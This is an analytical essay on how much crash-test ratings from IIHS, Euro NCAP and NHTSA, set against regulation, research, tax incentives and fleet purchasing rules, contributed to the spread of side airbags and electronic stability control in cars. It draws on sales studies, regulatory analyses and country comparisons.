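The rule still required improvements to many cars that already had side airbags. NHTSA tested 2004 and 2005 models and found that about 80 percent of those with head-protecting airbags met the new head limit, but only 56 percent of those with chest airbags met the chest limit. Some bags were too narrow for an angled crash. The rule may also have put chest airbags into more cars. By model year 2010, about 85 percent of vehicles in Kahane's count had torso protection, well above the 72 percent that makers had planned for the chest. The two figures cover slightly different groups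 of vehicles, but the rule's limit on chest injuries is a plausible reason for the difference. The 2003 commitment did not cover the chest, so it is not a plausible explanation.

### Europe's optional pole test

Euro NCAP offered carmakers a direct reward for head protection three years before IIHS did. From 2000, a maker whose car had head-protecting side airbags could ask for an extra pole test worth up to two points. The frontal and side-barrier tests together gave no more than 32 points, and a car needed 33 for five stars. The Renault Laguna became the first five-star car in 2001 because its pole test result lifted it past that threshold. Euro NCAP soon gave extra points for seat-belt reminders too, which made the pole test less important for reaching five stars.

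In 2009 Euro NCAP made the pole test a standard part of its assessment and gave it eight of the 36 points for adult protection, so carmakers could no longer skip it without seriously lowering their scores. European law did not require a pole test for new models until 2022. Anticipation of a law is therefore a much weaker explanation for curtain airbags in Europe in the early 2000s than for those in the United States.

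Small cars would be the best evidence. In the United States, head-protecting airbags began on expensive BMWs, Mercedes and Volvos, whose buyers might well have paid for them without any rating. In a supermini, the same equipment is a much larger share of the price. If curtain airbags became standard on superminis soon after 2000 or 2009, while cars of the same size in markets without a pole rating went without, that would be strong evidence that the ratings made the difference. The points alone show only that Euro NCAP gave carmakers a good reason to fit the airbags.

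Euro NCAP probably had some influence on cars sold in the United States as well. A Volvo or Volkswagen fitted with curtain airbags to do well in Euro NCAP's tests could be sold with them in America, and the American figures would include those airbags but not the reason for them.

### How much credit do ratings deserve?

Some of the growth was clearly not caused by the IIHS grades. Model year 2003 vehicles began reaching dealers in late 2002, before the institute had published any side grades, and 15 percent of them already had head protection. The share had risen by about 3 points a year since model year 1998. At that pace it would have reached only 35 percent by 2010, when the actual figure was 95 percent.

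Those 60 points are a generous upper limit on the combined effect of everything that changed after 2003, including the grades, the commitment and the proposed rule. New equipment often spreads slowly at first and then quickly, so some of the later growth might have happened without any of them. But the spread of side airbags as a whole had stalled between 2002 and 2005, so it is hard to believe that it was about to speed up by itself.

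Falling costs may have contributed, but the available figures don't establish that costs fell. Claims Journal reported that side airbags cost $500 to $700 as an option in 2006. A year later, NHTSA estimated that the most likely system, with curtains, chest airbags and two sensors, would cost $243 per vehicle. These figures can't be compared directly because the first is a retail price and the second is an estimate of cost. The drop from $177 to $33 between NHTSA's two estimates isn't evidence of falling costs either, since it came mainly from the agency's assumption that more vehicles would already have the airbags.

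Research on real crashes was another influence, and it is easy to confuse with the ratings because IIHS produced both. In 2003 the institute estimated that head-protecting side airbags cut the risk of death by about 45 percent for car drivers hit on their own side. Carmakers quoted that figure when they announced their commitment, and it would have been a good argument for the airbags even without the ratings. Later estimates were lower. Kahane (2014) found a 31 percent reduction for a curtain with a torso bag, 16 percent for a curtain alone and 8 percent for a torso bag alone.

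The timing doesn't separate the effects of the IIHS grades, the commitment and the proposed rule, because all three fit it equally well. NHTSA estimated that a maker needs more than two years to add a chest airbag to a model that has never had one, and three or four if the structure must change. A decision made in 2003 or 2004 would therefore start to show up around model years 2006 and 2007, when head protection began to spread faster.

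The evidence for regulatory pressure is more direct. Executives admitted that they had acted because Runge left them little choice, and the companies committed themselves before IIHS had published a side grade for a single ordinary car. Still, it is reasonable to credit IIHS with helping to steer carmakers towards head protection, and with giving the commitment a standard that outsiders could test. NHTSA's side stars did not measure head injury, and under them side airbags stalled at about a quarter of vehicles. IIHS then introduced a crash test that most cars could not do well in without head protection, and the industry adopted that test as its own target.

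However, it is unknown how many of the 60 points were due to the published grades. The fitment data are consistent with a small share or with more than half. The institute's claim that the spread of side airbags was "in large part a direct result" of its testing could be true if "testing" includes the commitment based on it, but the evidence is not enough to support the claim for the grades alone.

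Comparing types of vehicle could help separate the effect of IIHS grades from that of the commitment and the pole rule. IIHS seldom tests small sports cars, but the commitment and the rule covered both sports cars and family saloons. If sports cars gained head-protecting airbags as quickly as the saloons IIHS graded, the grades probably added little. A lag of several years would suggest that the grades mattered. Convertibles would have to be left out because they have no roof rail to hold a curtain airbag.

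## Did ratings spread electronic stability control before the law did?

Carmakers fitted electronic stability control (ESC) to about 10 percent of the model year 2003 vehicles they sold in the United States, and to 29 percent of those from model year 2006. In the summer of 2006 they told NHTSA that they planned to reach 71 percent by model year 2011. These figures come from NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007), which supported a rule requiring ESC in nearly every new light vehicle from model year 2012. An earlier count, in Insurance Journal's *Study Lauds Driver Stability Systems for Reducing Single Car Crashes by 35%* (2004), put the 2003 share at 7.4 percent.

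Between 2003 and 2006, the share grew by about 6 percentage points a year, twice the early pace of head-protecting side airbags. The law had little to do with that growth, because Congress first ordered a rule in August 2005, when model year 2006 vehicles were about to reach dealers and manufacturers had long since chosen their equipment.

The 71 percent is different because carmakers knew a rule was coming when they filed their plans, though not how fast. The 2005 act required the government to propose a rule on stability technology by October 2006 and finish it by April 2009. Carmakers filed their plans a year after the act, shortly before NHTSA published its proposal on 18 September 2006. NHTSA finished the rule two years early, in April 2007, and tightened its own schedule.

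| Vehicles built in the year from | Share with ESC in the proposal | Share with ESC in the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 30% | 55% |
| September 2009 | 60% | 75% |
| September 2010 | 90% | 95% |
| September 2011 | 100% | 100% |

A carmaker that exceeded its quota could carry the surplus forward as credits, counting vehicles built from June 2007 onward. Early installation of stability control after that date was therefore partly a response to the law, even when it came well before the deadlines.

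Cost helps explain which vehicles got ESC first. NHTSA estimated that the full system cost $479 per vehicle, including $368 for antilock brakes, so a vehicle that already had those needed only $111 more in equipment. The agency expected 99 percent of light trucks, a class that includes SUVs, to have antilock brakes by model year 2011. Judging from its cost figures, makers planned ESC for roughly three-quarters of light trucks and under two-thirds of cars.

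The evidence is less clear on how quickly makers fitted ESC once the rule was final. Viano, Parenteau and Teoh write in *Effect of ESC (electronic stability control) on tree and pole impacts* (2024) that essentially all light vehicles had it by model year 2009 and that NHTSA's schedule came "after the fact". They give no count to support this, and their analysis treats models from 2003 to 2009 as a mixture of vehicles with and without ESC. If they are right, makers fitted ESC faster than either the legal schedule or the plans they had filed three years earlier called for.

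### How NHTSA divided the credit

NHTSA estimated that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. In NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the final rule itself, the agency credited the rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of them. With the unrounded totals, the rule's share is:

1,547 ÷ 5,319 = 29 percent, and 2,534 ÷ 9,611 = 26 percent

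The remaining 71 to 74 percent comes from ESC that makers had already installed or said they would install. Both estimates of the law's share are close to 29 percent because makers planned to leave 29 percent of vehicles without ESC. The split therefore mostly reflects the makers' plans, and it changes a great deal if those plans poorly predict what would have happened without a law. The table below shows how much, assuming for simplicity that lives saved are proportional to the share of vehicles with ESC.

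| Fitment that makers would have reached without the rule | Lives a year due to the rule |
|---|---|
| 29%, no growth after model year 2006 | 3,800–6,800 |
| 61%, growth at the 2003–06 pace until 2011 | 2,100–3,700 |
| 71%, the makers' plans | 1,500–2,800 |
| 90% | 500–1,000 |

If makers raised their planned fitment because they expected a rule, NHTSA underestimated the law's effect. But its calculation also overstates that effect by assuming that voluntary fitment would never have risen above 71 percent, which was only the figure for one model year in a rising series.

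Joan Claybrook, by then president of Public Citizen, also thought the totals were too high. In *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* (2007), she pointed out that NHTSA had based them on the systems then on sale, while the rule allowed simpler ones. The rule did not require roll stability control, which acts when a vehicle starts to tip, and had no performance test for understeer, in which a car runs wide of the bend. NHTSA answered in the rule that nobody had a practical, repeatable test for understeer, and that makers were unlikely to remove understeer control when all their systems already had it. On either view, the rule extended existing equipment to the vehicles that lacked it.

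The voluntary share in NHTSA's split includes everything that makers did without a final rule, whatever their reason. It therefore doesn't measure what ratings achieved, although it is sometimes used that way.

### Which American ratings rewarded ESC?

ESC's greatest benefit is preventing rollovers, mainly by preventing the crashes in which a vehicle might roll over. But NHTSA at first calculated its rollover stars only from the height of a vehicle's centre of gravity and the distance between its left and right wheels, and ESC changes neither. An SUV therefore earned the same stars with or without ESC.

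The star ratings may still have had an indirect influence. According to NHTSA, manufacturers responded to them by widening many newer SUVs and adding roll stability control to some. The driving test that later supplemented the measurements gave manufacturers some reason to add the control, because vehicles could tip up during the test. This is NHTSA's interpretation of its own program, and the agency doesn't say how many vehicles were changed.

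IIHS was the first to make ESC a condition of an American safety award, starting with its 2007 awards. IIHS's *2006 Top Safety Picks* lists the Ford Five Hundred and the closely related Mercury Montego as gold winners and the Chevrolet Malibu as a silver winner. Only 13 vehicles qualified at first for the 2007 awards, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *2007 TOP SAFETY PICK award winners* (2006). All 13 came from foreign brands. CNNMoney's *Insurance group names 13 safest cars for '07* (2006) includes the Five Hundred and the Montego among five vehicles that the ESC requirement ruled out.

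The Sun Journal also lists the Malibu, though ESC may not have been the car's only problem. IIHS had also dropped the silver award, which a car could win with the second-highest grade for whiplash protection.

Ford was back on the list by May 2007, when Insurance Journal (2007) reported awards for the 2008 Taurus and Mercury Sable. Ford had renamed the two cars, and both now offered ESC. The institute's president said the criteria were meant to encourage "rapid addition of ESC". However, six months is a short time to engineer a new option, so Ford may have decided to add ESC before IIHS announced the condition, and the criteria may not have prompted the change.

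Under the criteria in IIHS's *2007 Top Safety Picks*, a winner "must offer" ESC, so Ford could meet that requirement by making it optional on the Taurus. The car could win even if its buyers did not get ESC, much as most Toyota RAV4 buyers had gone without side airbags.

Timing limits the award's influence much more. IIHS announced the ESC condition in November 2006, two months after NHTSA had proposed the rule. By then 29 percent of new vehicles had the system, and makers had filed plans to fit it to 71 percent. They may have heard about the condition in advance, but there is no sign that it shaped those plans. The award could have sped up fitment from 2007 onwards, and the number of winners did grow, to 34 at the start of the 2008 awards according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *IIHS* (2007). But that growth could also reflect pickups becoming eligible for the first time, improved crash results,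 and the law's first quota, which was less than a year away.

### What ESC does to crash rates

Research is a more likely cause of ESC's early growth in the United States than ratings. In October 2004, IIHS reported that ESC cut the risk of a single-vehicle crash by about 40 percent and the risk of a fatal one by more than half (Insurance-Canada.ca, *Electronic Stability Control Effectively Reduces Single-Vehicle Crash Risk*, 2004). News outlets also covered a preliminary NHTSA study that month. According to Viano and colleagues, the domestic carmakers announced within a month of the IIHS study that they planned to make ESC standard on SUVs.

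Those companies must have been considering it already, because automakers don't commit a whole class of vehicles after only a few weeks' thought. Teoh, one of the three authors, also works for IIHS. Still, the sequence is more direct than any link between ESC and American ratings, and the studies found the largest effect in SUVs.

Most of the main estimates below come from the review by Viano and colleagues. Erke's figures pool eight international studies and come from SWOV's *Electronic Stability Control (ESC)*.

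| Estimate | Fall in single-vehicle crashes | Fall in fatal single-vehicle crashes |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2004 | 41% | 56% |
| NHTSA, 2004, cars | 35% | 30% |
| NHTSA, 2004, SUVs | 67% | 63% |
| IIHS, 2006, cars | 33% | 53% |
| IIHS, 2006, SUVs | 49% | 59% |
| NHTSA, 2007, cars | 34% | – |
| NHTSA, 2007, SUVs | 59% | – |
| Erke, 2008, pooled | 46% (injury crashes only) | 49% |

NHTSA estimated in 2007 that electronic stability control reduced single-vehicle rollovers by 71 percent for cars and 84 percent for SUVs. Its effect on collisions between vehicles is less certain. Erke found 32 percent fewer fatal collisions but no reduction in those that caused only injuries. IIHS estimated in 2006 that stability control reduced the total number of crashes by only 7 percent, because most crashes don't begin with a skid.

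Researchers rarely know how far each car has travelled or how its owner drives, so many of them use a method called induced exposure. They compare crashes that ESC might prevent with crashes that it should not affect, such as being hit from behind. Suppose that cars without ESC have 200 skidding crashes for every 100 in which they are hit from behind, and that cars with ESC have 120. The estimated reduction is 40 percent. But if cautious people are more likely to buy ESC, some of that reduction would be due to the drivers, because cautious drivers skid less often anyway but are hit from behind about as often as others.

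af Wahlberg and Dorn (2024) argue in a review of the evidence that self-selection of this kind, together with the method, may have inflated the estimates. Their objection has less force against NHTSA's first study, which compared models that had ESC with the same models from earlier years that did not. Buyers of a given model probably change little from one year to the next. The later cars were newer, however, and may have differed in other ways.

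Viano and colleagues also found that deaths per registered vehicle were 65 percent lower in crashes with poles, and 60 percent lower in crashes with trees, for models from 2010 to 2020 than for those from 1990 to 2002. Curtain airbags and stronger vehicle bodies contributed to these declines, so they are weak evidence of ESC's effect alone. Even if ESC's true effect were half the usual estimate, it would be large for one piece of equipment, and carmakers in 2004 had only the high estimates.

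### Sweden without stars or a law

In Sweden, about 15 percent of new cars had ESC in 2003. A campaign to promote it began in the middle of that year. Within 48 months the share had passed 90 percent, and by late 2008 it was about 98 percent. (The European Commission's *What is Electronic Stability Control (ESC)?* dates the 90 percent to 2006, somewhat earlier.)

Euro NCAP's star ratings did not count ESC until January 2009, so before then fitting it could not change the rating of a car sold in Sweden. A legal requirement is also unlikely to have caused ESC's spread there, since the European Commission did not propose one until 2008. The campaign's supporters were sceptical of waiting for a law. Claes Tingvall, both director of traffic safety at the Swedish Road Administration and chairman of Euro NCAP, said in *Control order* (Mathioudakis, 2005) that regulators could take up to a decade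 to decide.

The campaign began with a Swedish study that Tingvall and his colleagues presented in 2003. They found that cars with ESC were 22 percent less likely to crash, and recommended the system for all new cars. A later version, summarised by SWOV, found that ESC reduced serious skidding crashes by 56 percent on wet roads and 49 percent on ice or snow, though both figures have margins of error of more than 20 points either way. The figures were still persuasive in Sweden, where winter roads are often icy.

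Research bodies then publicised the findings, with support from the government, workplace-safety groups and the media. Tingvall said that nobody in the late 1990s knew what ESC could do, and that demand rose quickly once the results came out. By 2005, he said, people would criticise a fleet manager who chose cars without it.

The Road Administration would rent only cars that had ESC, five stars for occupant protection and a seat-belt reminder for the driver, according to the European Transport Safety Council's report *Boost the market for safer cars across the EU* (2009). Other public bodies and private companies adopted the same requirements, and Hertz, Avis and Europcar upgraded their fleets to meet them.

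The insurer Folksam had published its own guide to safe cars since 1984. By November 2007, it required ESC, a five-star rating and approved whiplash protection for any car it listed as "safe" based on laboratory results. It also listed cars that had proved safe in real crashes.

Importers had to cooperate, because they decide which equipment is standard in their own market. Tingvall argued to them that most of the cost of ESC lies in developing it, so a maker that has already developed it for one country saves little by leaving it out in another.

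Nobody tried these measures one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Most of the account of the campaign's success comes from the people who promoted it. But cheaper parts do not easily explain the overall result, because prices would have fallen in the rest of Europe too. In the first half of 2008, the European average was 53 percent, while Sweden was well above 90 percent.

Swedes buy larger cars than most Europeans, and large cars got ESC first. British figures give an idea of how much size mattered. RoadSafe's *ESC installation to count in NCAP Star Rating* reports that in early 2008, ESC was fitted to 11 percent of newly registered city cars, 14 percent of superminis and 63 percent of lower-medium cars, the size of a Volkswagen Golf. City cars made up 6 percent of registrations, superminis a third and lower-medium cars 39 percent.

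If Britain had sold no superminis or city cars at all, and every car above the lower-medium class had had ESC, its overall rate would have been about 76 percent. Sweden's was more than 20 points higher, so car size cannot account for all of the difference. (RoadSafe's class figures don't quite agree with its British total of 56 percent. They add up to 52 at most.)

### The same car with and without ESC

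Country comparisons are useful because a model's crash rating was the same across Europe, while its equipment was not.

| Market | First figure | Later figures | Rating or award first required ESC | Law first required ESC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | About 15% (2003) | Over 90% (2007), about 98% (late 2008) | 2009 | 2011 |
| Denmark | 30% (2003) | 90% (2008) | 2009 | 2011 |
| Britain | 20% (2003) | 48% (2007), 56% (early 2008) | 2009 | 2011 |
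| European average | 50% (2007) | 53% (early 2008) | 2009 | 2011 |
| Victoria, Australia | 22% (2006) | Close to 60% (end of 2009) | 2008 | 2011 |
| United States | 10% (model year 2003) | 29% (model year 2006) | November 2006 | September 2008, in stages |

Euro NCAP published a survey of ESC availability in each country. What Car?'s *Shamed* reports that some cars had ESC as standard on every version in one country but were not available with it at all in another. It was most often missing in Ireland, Malta and Greece, and most often standard in Denmark, Germany and Sweden. An earlier survey, which Autocar covered, put Britain near the bottom with Malta and Ireland. In 2005, Tingvall complained that Toyota and Ford did not offer ESC on the new Yaris and Focus in Australia, although both cars had it as standard in many European countries.

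Toyota sold the Yaris with ESC in some countries and without it in others, though the production cost was much the same and the crash-test stars were identical, so carmakers were responding to something local. When Euro NCAP criticised Kia for selling so many models without standard ESC, Kia replied that people did not want it and that only 2 percent of its buyers chose it. That figure is weak evidence that buyers didn't want ESC, because people who have never heard of a feature won't pay extra for it. What Car? put the cost to carmakers at as little as £200.

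The surveys were also a kind of public ranking, and they may have embarrassed some makers. Ford, Hyundai, Mazda and Mitsubishi were fitting stability control as standard more often by the time of the survey that singled out Kia and Vauxhall. The results don't show whether the criticism was the reason.

The spread of ESC in Denmark seems to have a simpler explanation, a tax deduction for the system introduced in 2003. Denmark has one of the highest car registration taxes in Europe. If a country taxes cars at 100 percent of their price, a €300 system adds €600 to the buyer's bill, and exempting the system cuts that to €300. ESC's share of new Danish cars rose from 30 to 90 percent in five years, and Jesper Solund of the Danish Road Safety Council told ETSC he was convinced that the tax system had played a strong role.

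He is probably right, but the deduction can't be the only cause. Denmark's 30 percent in 2003 was already higher than the British or Swedish figure, unless the deduction had begun to work within the year. The first studies of ESC also came out in 2003. Sweden's rate rose further over much the same period, and ETSC describes no such tax break there. A tax deduction and a campaign aimed at large buyers both look like effective ways to raise fitment without star ratings or a mandate.

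Victoria is a less clear case. The Transport Accident Commission, the state's public injury insurer, advertised both ESC and curtain airbags. *Penetration of Electronic Stability Control and Curtain Airbags in the Victorian market* (2010) reports that between 2006 and the end of 2009, the share of new vehicles with ESC rose from 22 percent to close to 60 percent, and the share with curtain airbags rose from 24 to nearly 50 percent. It presents these increases as a success for public education, which it credits with creating the demand that then allowed the government to legislate.

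In 2008, halfway through the rise, the government announced legislation to require ESC from 2011 and curtain airbags from 2012. The Australasian NCAP had also decided that, from 2008, only cars with ESC could earn five stars. For about half the period, makers selling in Victoria therefore faced the advertising, a rating condition and an approaching mandate together. ESC gained about 12 points more than curtain airbags, and either the star condition or the earlier legal deadline could explain the difference. Yearly figures for the other Australian states, which had the same ratings without the Victorian advertising, would be far better evidence of the campaign's effect.

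### Five stars and a European law in the same year

Euro NCAP had recommended ESC to buyers since 2005, but cars without it lost no stars until the overall rating was introduced in 2009. According to RoadSafe, a model then needed ESC as standard on 85 percent of its range to earn five stars. The threshold was to rise every year as a legal requirement approached.

| Year | ESC needed as standard for five stars | European law |
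|---|---|---|
| 2008 | None | Commission proposes a duty |
| 2009 | 85% of the model's range | Parliament votes for the duty in March |
| 2010 | 90% | – |
| 2011 | 95% | Duty covers new models from November |
| 2012 | 100% | – |
| 2014 | 100% | Duty covers all new cars from November |

Euro NCAP scheduled its results for 19 February, and the European Parliament voted on 10 March. Carmakers had known about both plans since 2008. A firm designing a car in 2009 for sale in 2012 had to include ESC by law and would have wanted it for the star rating anyway, so its decision doesn't show which mattered more. The European averages don't show this either, because a rise after 2009 would fit both explanations, and half of new cars already had ESC before either plan took effect.

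The law and the ratings did not apply to quite the same cars, however. Under the law, a model already on sale could go without ESC until November 2014, while any new rating took its equipment into account immediately. ETSC reports two such cases among the first six cars that Euro NCAP assessed under the 2009 rules. The Mitsubishi Lancer earned five stars and the Subaru Impreza four, but in some countries both makers sold versions for which ESC was not even an option. After the assessments, both promised to change this. They could act quickly because the system was already available on other versions of the same cars, and the law would not have forced them to act for another five years. These are the clearest instances of a rating changing who got ESC, although they were only promises and neither car was a big seller in Europe.

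## Who makes a poor rating costly to a carmaker?

Mitsubishi and Subaru made their promises about ESC within about two months of Euro NCAP's 2009 assessments, probably before the results could have affected their sales much. A rating can hurt a carmaker only if somebody else acts on it. Private buyers may choose another car, companies and governments may remove the model from their purchasing lists, and insurers may charge more to cover it. Journalists and rival makers may publicise the grade, and regulators may treat bad results as a reason to write a law. Engineers and executives may also hate losing to a competitor.

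### How many buyers know the ratings?

In February 2010, a polling firm asked 928 American drivers about choosing a car. In *Consumer Survey about Vehicle Choice*, a study for IIHS, McCartt and Wells (2010) report that 86 percent called safety very important. But when drivers were asked an open question about what they would look for in a new car, only 21 percent mentioned safety, half as many as mentioned fuel economy. The open question is probably the better guide, since few people will tell an interviewer that they don't care about safety.

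Most drivers knew only vaguely about the ratings. About 78 percent had seen ratings or crash-test information, and two-thirds of those had found it useful in choosing a vehicle. But only 14 percent could give their own car's rating, and only 30 percent said they knew who tests or rates cars. Of those, 24 percent named IIHS and 13 percent named NHTSA or its stars, or about 7 and 4 percent of all drivers. The sample included people who never buy new cars, so new-car buyers may know more.

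In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to make its crash-test results better known, and the agency tried out an advertisement headed "Don't Accidentally Find Out How Safe Your Car Is". By then the agency had been publishing results for 12 years, and Honda had long since improved the Civic.

Buyers who use ratings tend to use them late in their search. According to the National Academies committee, surveys suggest that people first settle on a type of vehicle that suits their needs and budget, then use safety to narrow the choice of models. A buyer put off by a small SUV's poor rating is therefore more likely to choose another small SUV than a different kind of car, and the carmaker loses the sale to a direct competitor.

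### What an award does to sales

Well-rated cars may also be newer or better made, so comparing their sales with those of badly rated cars is a misleading way to measure the effect of ratings. In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, Duong and Scott (2025) avoid this problem by using changes in the rules for IIHS's Top Safety Pick award. For example, IIHS set no minimum grade for one of its eight tests in 2017, but in 2018 a winner needed at least "acceptable" on that test, so an unchanged car with a worse grade could lose the award.

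They applied this idea to new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019, using a model of this form:

log(sales) = β × award + effects of the eight test grades + effect of the model + effect of the city, make and year + error

Because the equation already accounts for the grades, β measures what the award itself adds to sales. Duong and Scott estimate that it adds about 11 percent. The average model had 0.6 percent of the market, so an award would raise its share to between 0.66 and 0.67 percent.

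As a check, they tested whether a car sold better if it met the award criteria of earlier years, which buyers had no reason to care about. It did not, though with five years of data the estimates are imprecise. A smaller sample with NHTSA ratings gave a similar result. The working paper also estimates that the award cuts the risk of death in a collision by 160 percent, which is impossible, but the sales estimate doesn't depend on that figure.

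The 11 percent also includes the effect of advertising, because dealers and carmakers promote the winners. For a carmaker deciding whether to try for an award, it makes no difference whether buyers looked up the result or saw it in a commercial.

A national study, *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020), also found that the award made a model more attractive to buyers. It analysed monthly American sales from 2013 to 2017 and found no sign that buyers used the more detailed grades behind the award. Households with children were no more likely than others to own a winning model, which surprised the researchers.

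Only about a third of the vehicles in that study had an award. A car that IIHS grades "poor" in one test doesn't get one, but neither did most of the vehicles in the study, so buyers who look only for the award can't tell the worst car from one that just missed it.

A maker can also keep a badly rated car selling by cutting its price instead of improving it. Liu and his colleagues simulated a market in which buyers saw an exact safety score instead of the award. With prices fixed, some award-winning cars that were less safe than buyers had believed lost up to half their sales, and driver deaths fell by 7.4 percent. When makers could adjust prices, these cars became about 10 percent cheaper, and deaths fell by only 5.2 percent. Both estimates of the fall in deaths are probably too high, because buyers in the simulation respond to small differences in the score, while the same study found that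 real buyers ignore detailed grades.

Neither study looks at share prices, so they don't show whether investors regard a bad rating as a serious loss.

### A good grade and a poor one

IIHS has also studied what happens just after it publishes results. On 16 May 2013 it released grades for 13 small SUVs in its small overlap test, a frontal crash involving a quarter of the car's width. The Subaru Forester did best, and the Jeep Patriot was one of five rated poor. Television covered the results in 790 broadcasts with an estimated audience of 63.4 million, and many of the broadcasts used these two cars as examples.

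A survey firm then telephoned 275 dealers of each make. *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales* (Cicchino, 2013) gives the sales of the 261 Subaru and 269 Jeep dealers who supplied figures. The rows below for other models come from subtracting the tested car's sales from each make's total.

| | Sales in the week before | Sales in the week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
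| Subaru Forester | 1,243 | 1,422 | +14% |
| Other Subaru models | 2,727 | 2,975 | +9% |
| Jeep Patriot | 426 | 419 | −2% |
| Other Jeep models | 1,888 | 1,906 | +1% |

If Forester sales had grown only as fast as those of other Subarus, the dealers would have sold about 1,356. The good grade accounts for perhaps 66 extra cars, or one for every four dealerships. The true effect could be larger if the publicity also helped Subaru's other models, or smaller because the second week ran into the Memorial Day weekend, when many dealers hold sales. An earlier survey of 206 dealerships found a bigger jump, according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013). After the Volvo S60 earned a good grade in August 2012, its sales rose by 41 percent in a week and those of all Volvos by 18 percent.

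The poor grade seems to have done the Patriot almost no harm. Only 14 of the 275 Jeep dealers remembered any customer who had second thoughts because of Jeep's crash tests. Only 38 percent of the people who ran Jeep dealerships knew about the poor grade, while 93 percent of those who ran Subaru dealerships knew about the good one, though Jeep, unlike Subaru, had no reason to spread the news. More Jeep dealers than Subaru dealers refused to take part, and one week is too short to show whether the Patriot lost sales later. But these results fit with the research on the award, in which a bad result hurts a carmaker mainly by denying it the extra sales that a good one brings. The Rover 100, whose sales collapsed after it earned one star, looks like an exception, but it was already an old design.

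Buyers also care more about some ratings than others. ETSC reports that new cars sold in the European Union in 2008 earned on average 88 percent of Euro NCAP's points for protecting the people inside, but only 36 percent of its points for protecting pedestrians. Euro NCAP ran both tests and published both results. Self-interest probably explains much of the gap, since a stronger body protects the buyer's own family and a softer bonnet protects strangers, though engineering difficulties may also explain part of it. A French road-safety league and a consumer magazine tried to change buyers' priorities by ranking cars on their "citizenship", which included the danger to pedestrians and to people in other cars. ETSC gives no evidence that this affected sales.

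### Buyers with a rule book

If an organisation buys only five-star cars, a carmaker that misses the fifth star loses the whole order, whereas a private buyer can still accept four stars in return for a lower price. ETSC says that companies and public bodies buy a large proportion of Europe's new cars, which makes five-star rules potentially powerful.

The Swedish Road Administration had unusually detailed rules for the cars it rented. Slides by the agency's Anders Lie (2009) list them.

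| Length of rental | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Under six months | Five Euro NCAP stars for occupant protection; ESC; a seat-belt reminder for the driver; at least a middling grade for whiplash protection |
| Over six months | All of the above, plus at least two stars for pedestrian protection; a device that stops a drunk driver from starting the car; a system that shows the speed limit or warns when the driver exceeds it |

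Lie advised other governments to "be the market". By April 2009, a new Swedish law required all government bodies to buy or rent only cars with five stars for occupant protection.

It is unclear how many cars these rules covered. Hertz's sales director in Sweden told ETSC that meeting the administration's criteria had been "a real challenge" and that more than 60 percent of the company's cars were by then "green cars", all with five stars. ETSC doesn't give the size of the fleet or any total for the public sector.

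The national figures are only weak evidence that the purchasing rules work. In 2008, more than 60 percent of new cars sold in Sweden had five stars for occupant protection, compared with 53 percent across the EU. But Ireland and Norway also passed 60 percent, and ETSC describes no purchasing rule in either country. Swedes also buy large cars, which tend to protect their occupants well and pedestrians badly.

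Sweden had the second-lowest share of cars with three stars for pedestrian protection, but it came fifth when ETSC counted two-star and three-star cars together. The Road Administration had asked for two stars. These results are what one would expect if makers and importers supplied only what large buyers required, though they could be a coincidence.

### What insurers gain

When a safer car reduces injuries, the saving goes to whichever insurer covers that car. A company that paid for crash tests alone would bear the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so insurers have good reason to pay for the tests together. According to Duong and Scott, the three associations that founded IIHS in 1959 represented 80 percent of the American car insurance market. Most of any saving would therefore go to companies that had helped pay for the work.

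It is much less clear whether insurers charge less for a well-rated car. They already have claims records for each model, which also reflect how its owners drive and what it costs to repair. A crash grade is most useful to them when a model is too new to have one. Premiums also cover damage and injuries to other people, which the grade doesn't measure, so a car can protect its occupants very well and still be expensive to insure. Any discount for a good grade is therefore likely to be small, and insurers probably influence carmakers more through the tests they fund than through the premiums they charge.

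### Rating the worst-equipped version

Carmakers often sell the same model with different equipment in different countries. Euro NCAP used to test the best-selling version, which the manufacturer identified. In 2007 it began gradually switching to the version with the "lowest safety specification", a change due to finish in 2012. Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, told ETSC that the ratings would then better reflect the cars on sale in Central and Eastern Europe, and that he hoped the change would make safety equipment standard throughout the EU. As part of this change, from 2009 five stars required ESC on a rising minimum share of each model's range.

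The following example uses an invented model that needs curtain airbags to earn its fifth star.

| Market | Cars sold | Availability of curtain airbags | Cars that have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100,000 | Standard | 100,000 |
| Country B | 60,000 | Option, chosen by 20% of buyers | 12,000 |
| Country C | 40,000 | Not available | 0 |
| Total | 200,000 | | 112,000 |

If Euro NCAP tests the best-selling version, the one from Country A, the model earns five stars. The maker can advertise that rating in all three countries, although only 56 percent of its cars have the airbags and buyers in Country C can't get them. If Euro NCAP rates the worst-equipped version, the model loses its fifth star everywhere. To regain it, the maker must fit airbags to the other 88,000 cars.

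Suppose this costs €150 per car, or €13.2 million a year, and that losing the star would reduce the maker's sales in Country A by 5 percent. If the maker earns €3,000 on each car, it would lose €15 million. It is therefore cheaper to fit the airbags everywhere. Because some buyers in Country A pay attention to the rating, buyers in Countries B and C get the airbags too, even if none of them has heard of Euro NCAP.

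The outcome depends on the exact threshold. If the rule required airbags in only 85 percent of cars sold, the maker would need them in 170,000 cars. It could equip every car in Country B and just 10,000 in Country C, leaving 30,000 buyers there without them. A maker could also settle for four stars or stop selling the model in Country C.

Seat-belt reminders show that this kind of incentive can work, though not on its own. From 2002, Euro NCAP gave a car up to three extra points for reminders, but only if they were standard, and ETSC says the points could decide between four and five stars. The share of new EU cars with a reminder for the driver rose from about 56 percent in 2005 to 70 percent in 2008. European law probably did not cause the rise, since ETSC was still hoping in 2009 that lawmakers would prioritize reminders. But in 2008, 97 percent of large executive cars had one, compared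 with 68 percent of superminis, so even a cheap feature that earned points reached small cars later.

### Do makers respond when few buyers do?

Few buyers need to change their minds for a model's sales to rise 11 percent. For an average model with 0.6 percent of the market, that gain amounts to 0.066 percent of all new-car buyers, or about one in 1,500. An award can therefore be worth having even if most drivers know almost nothing about the ratings.

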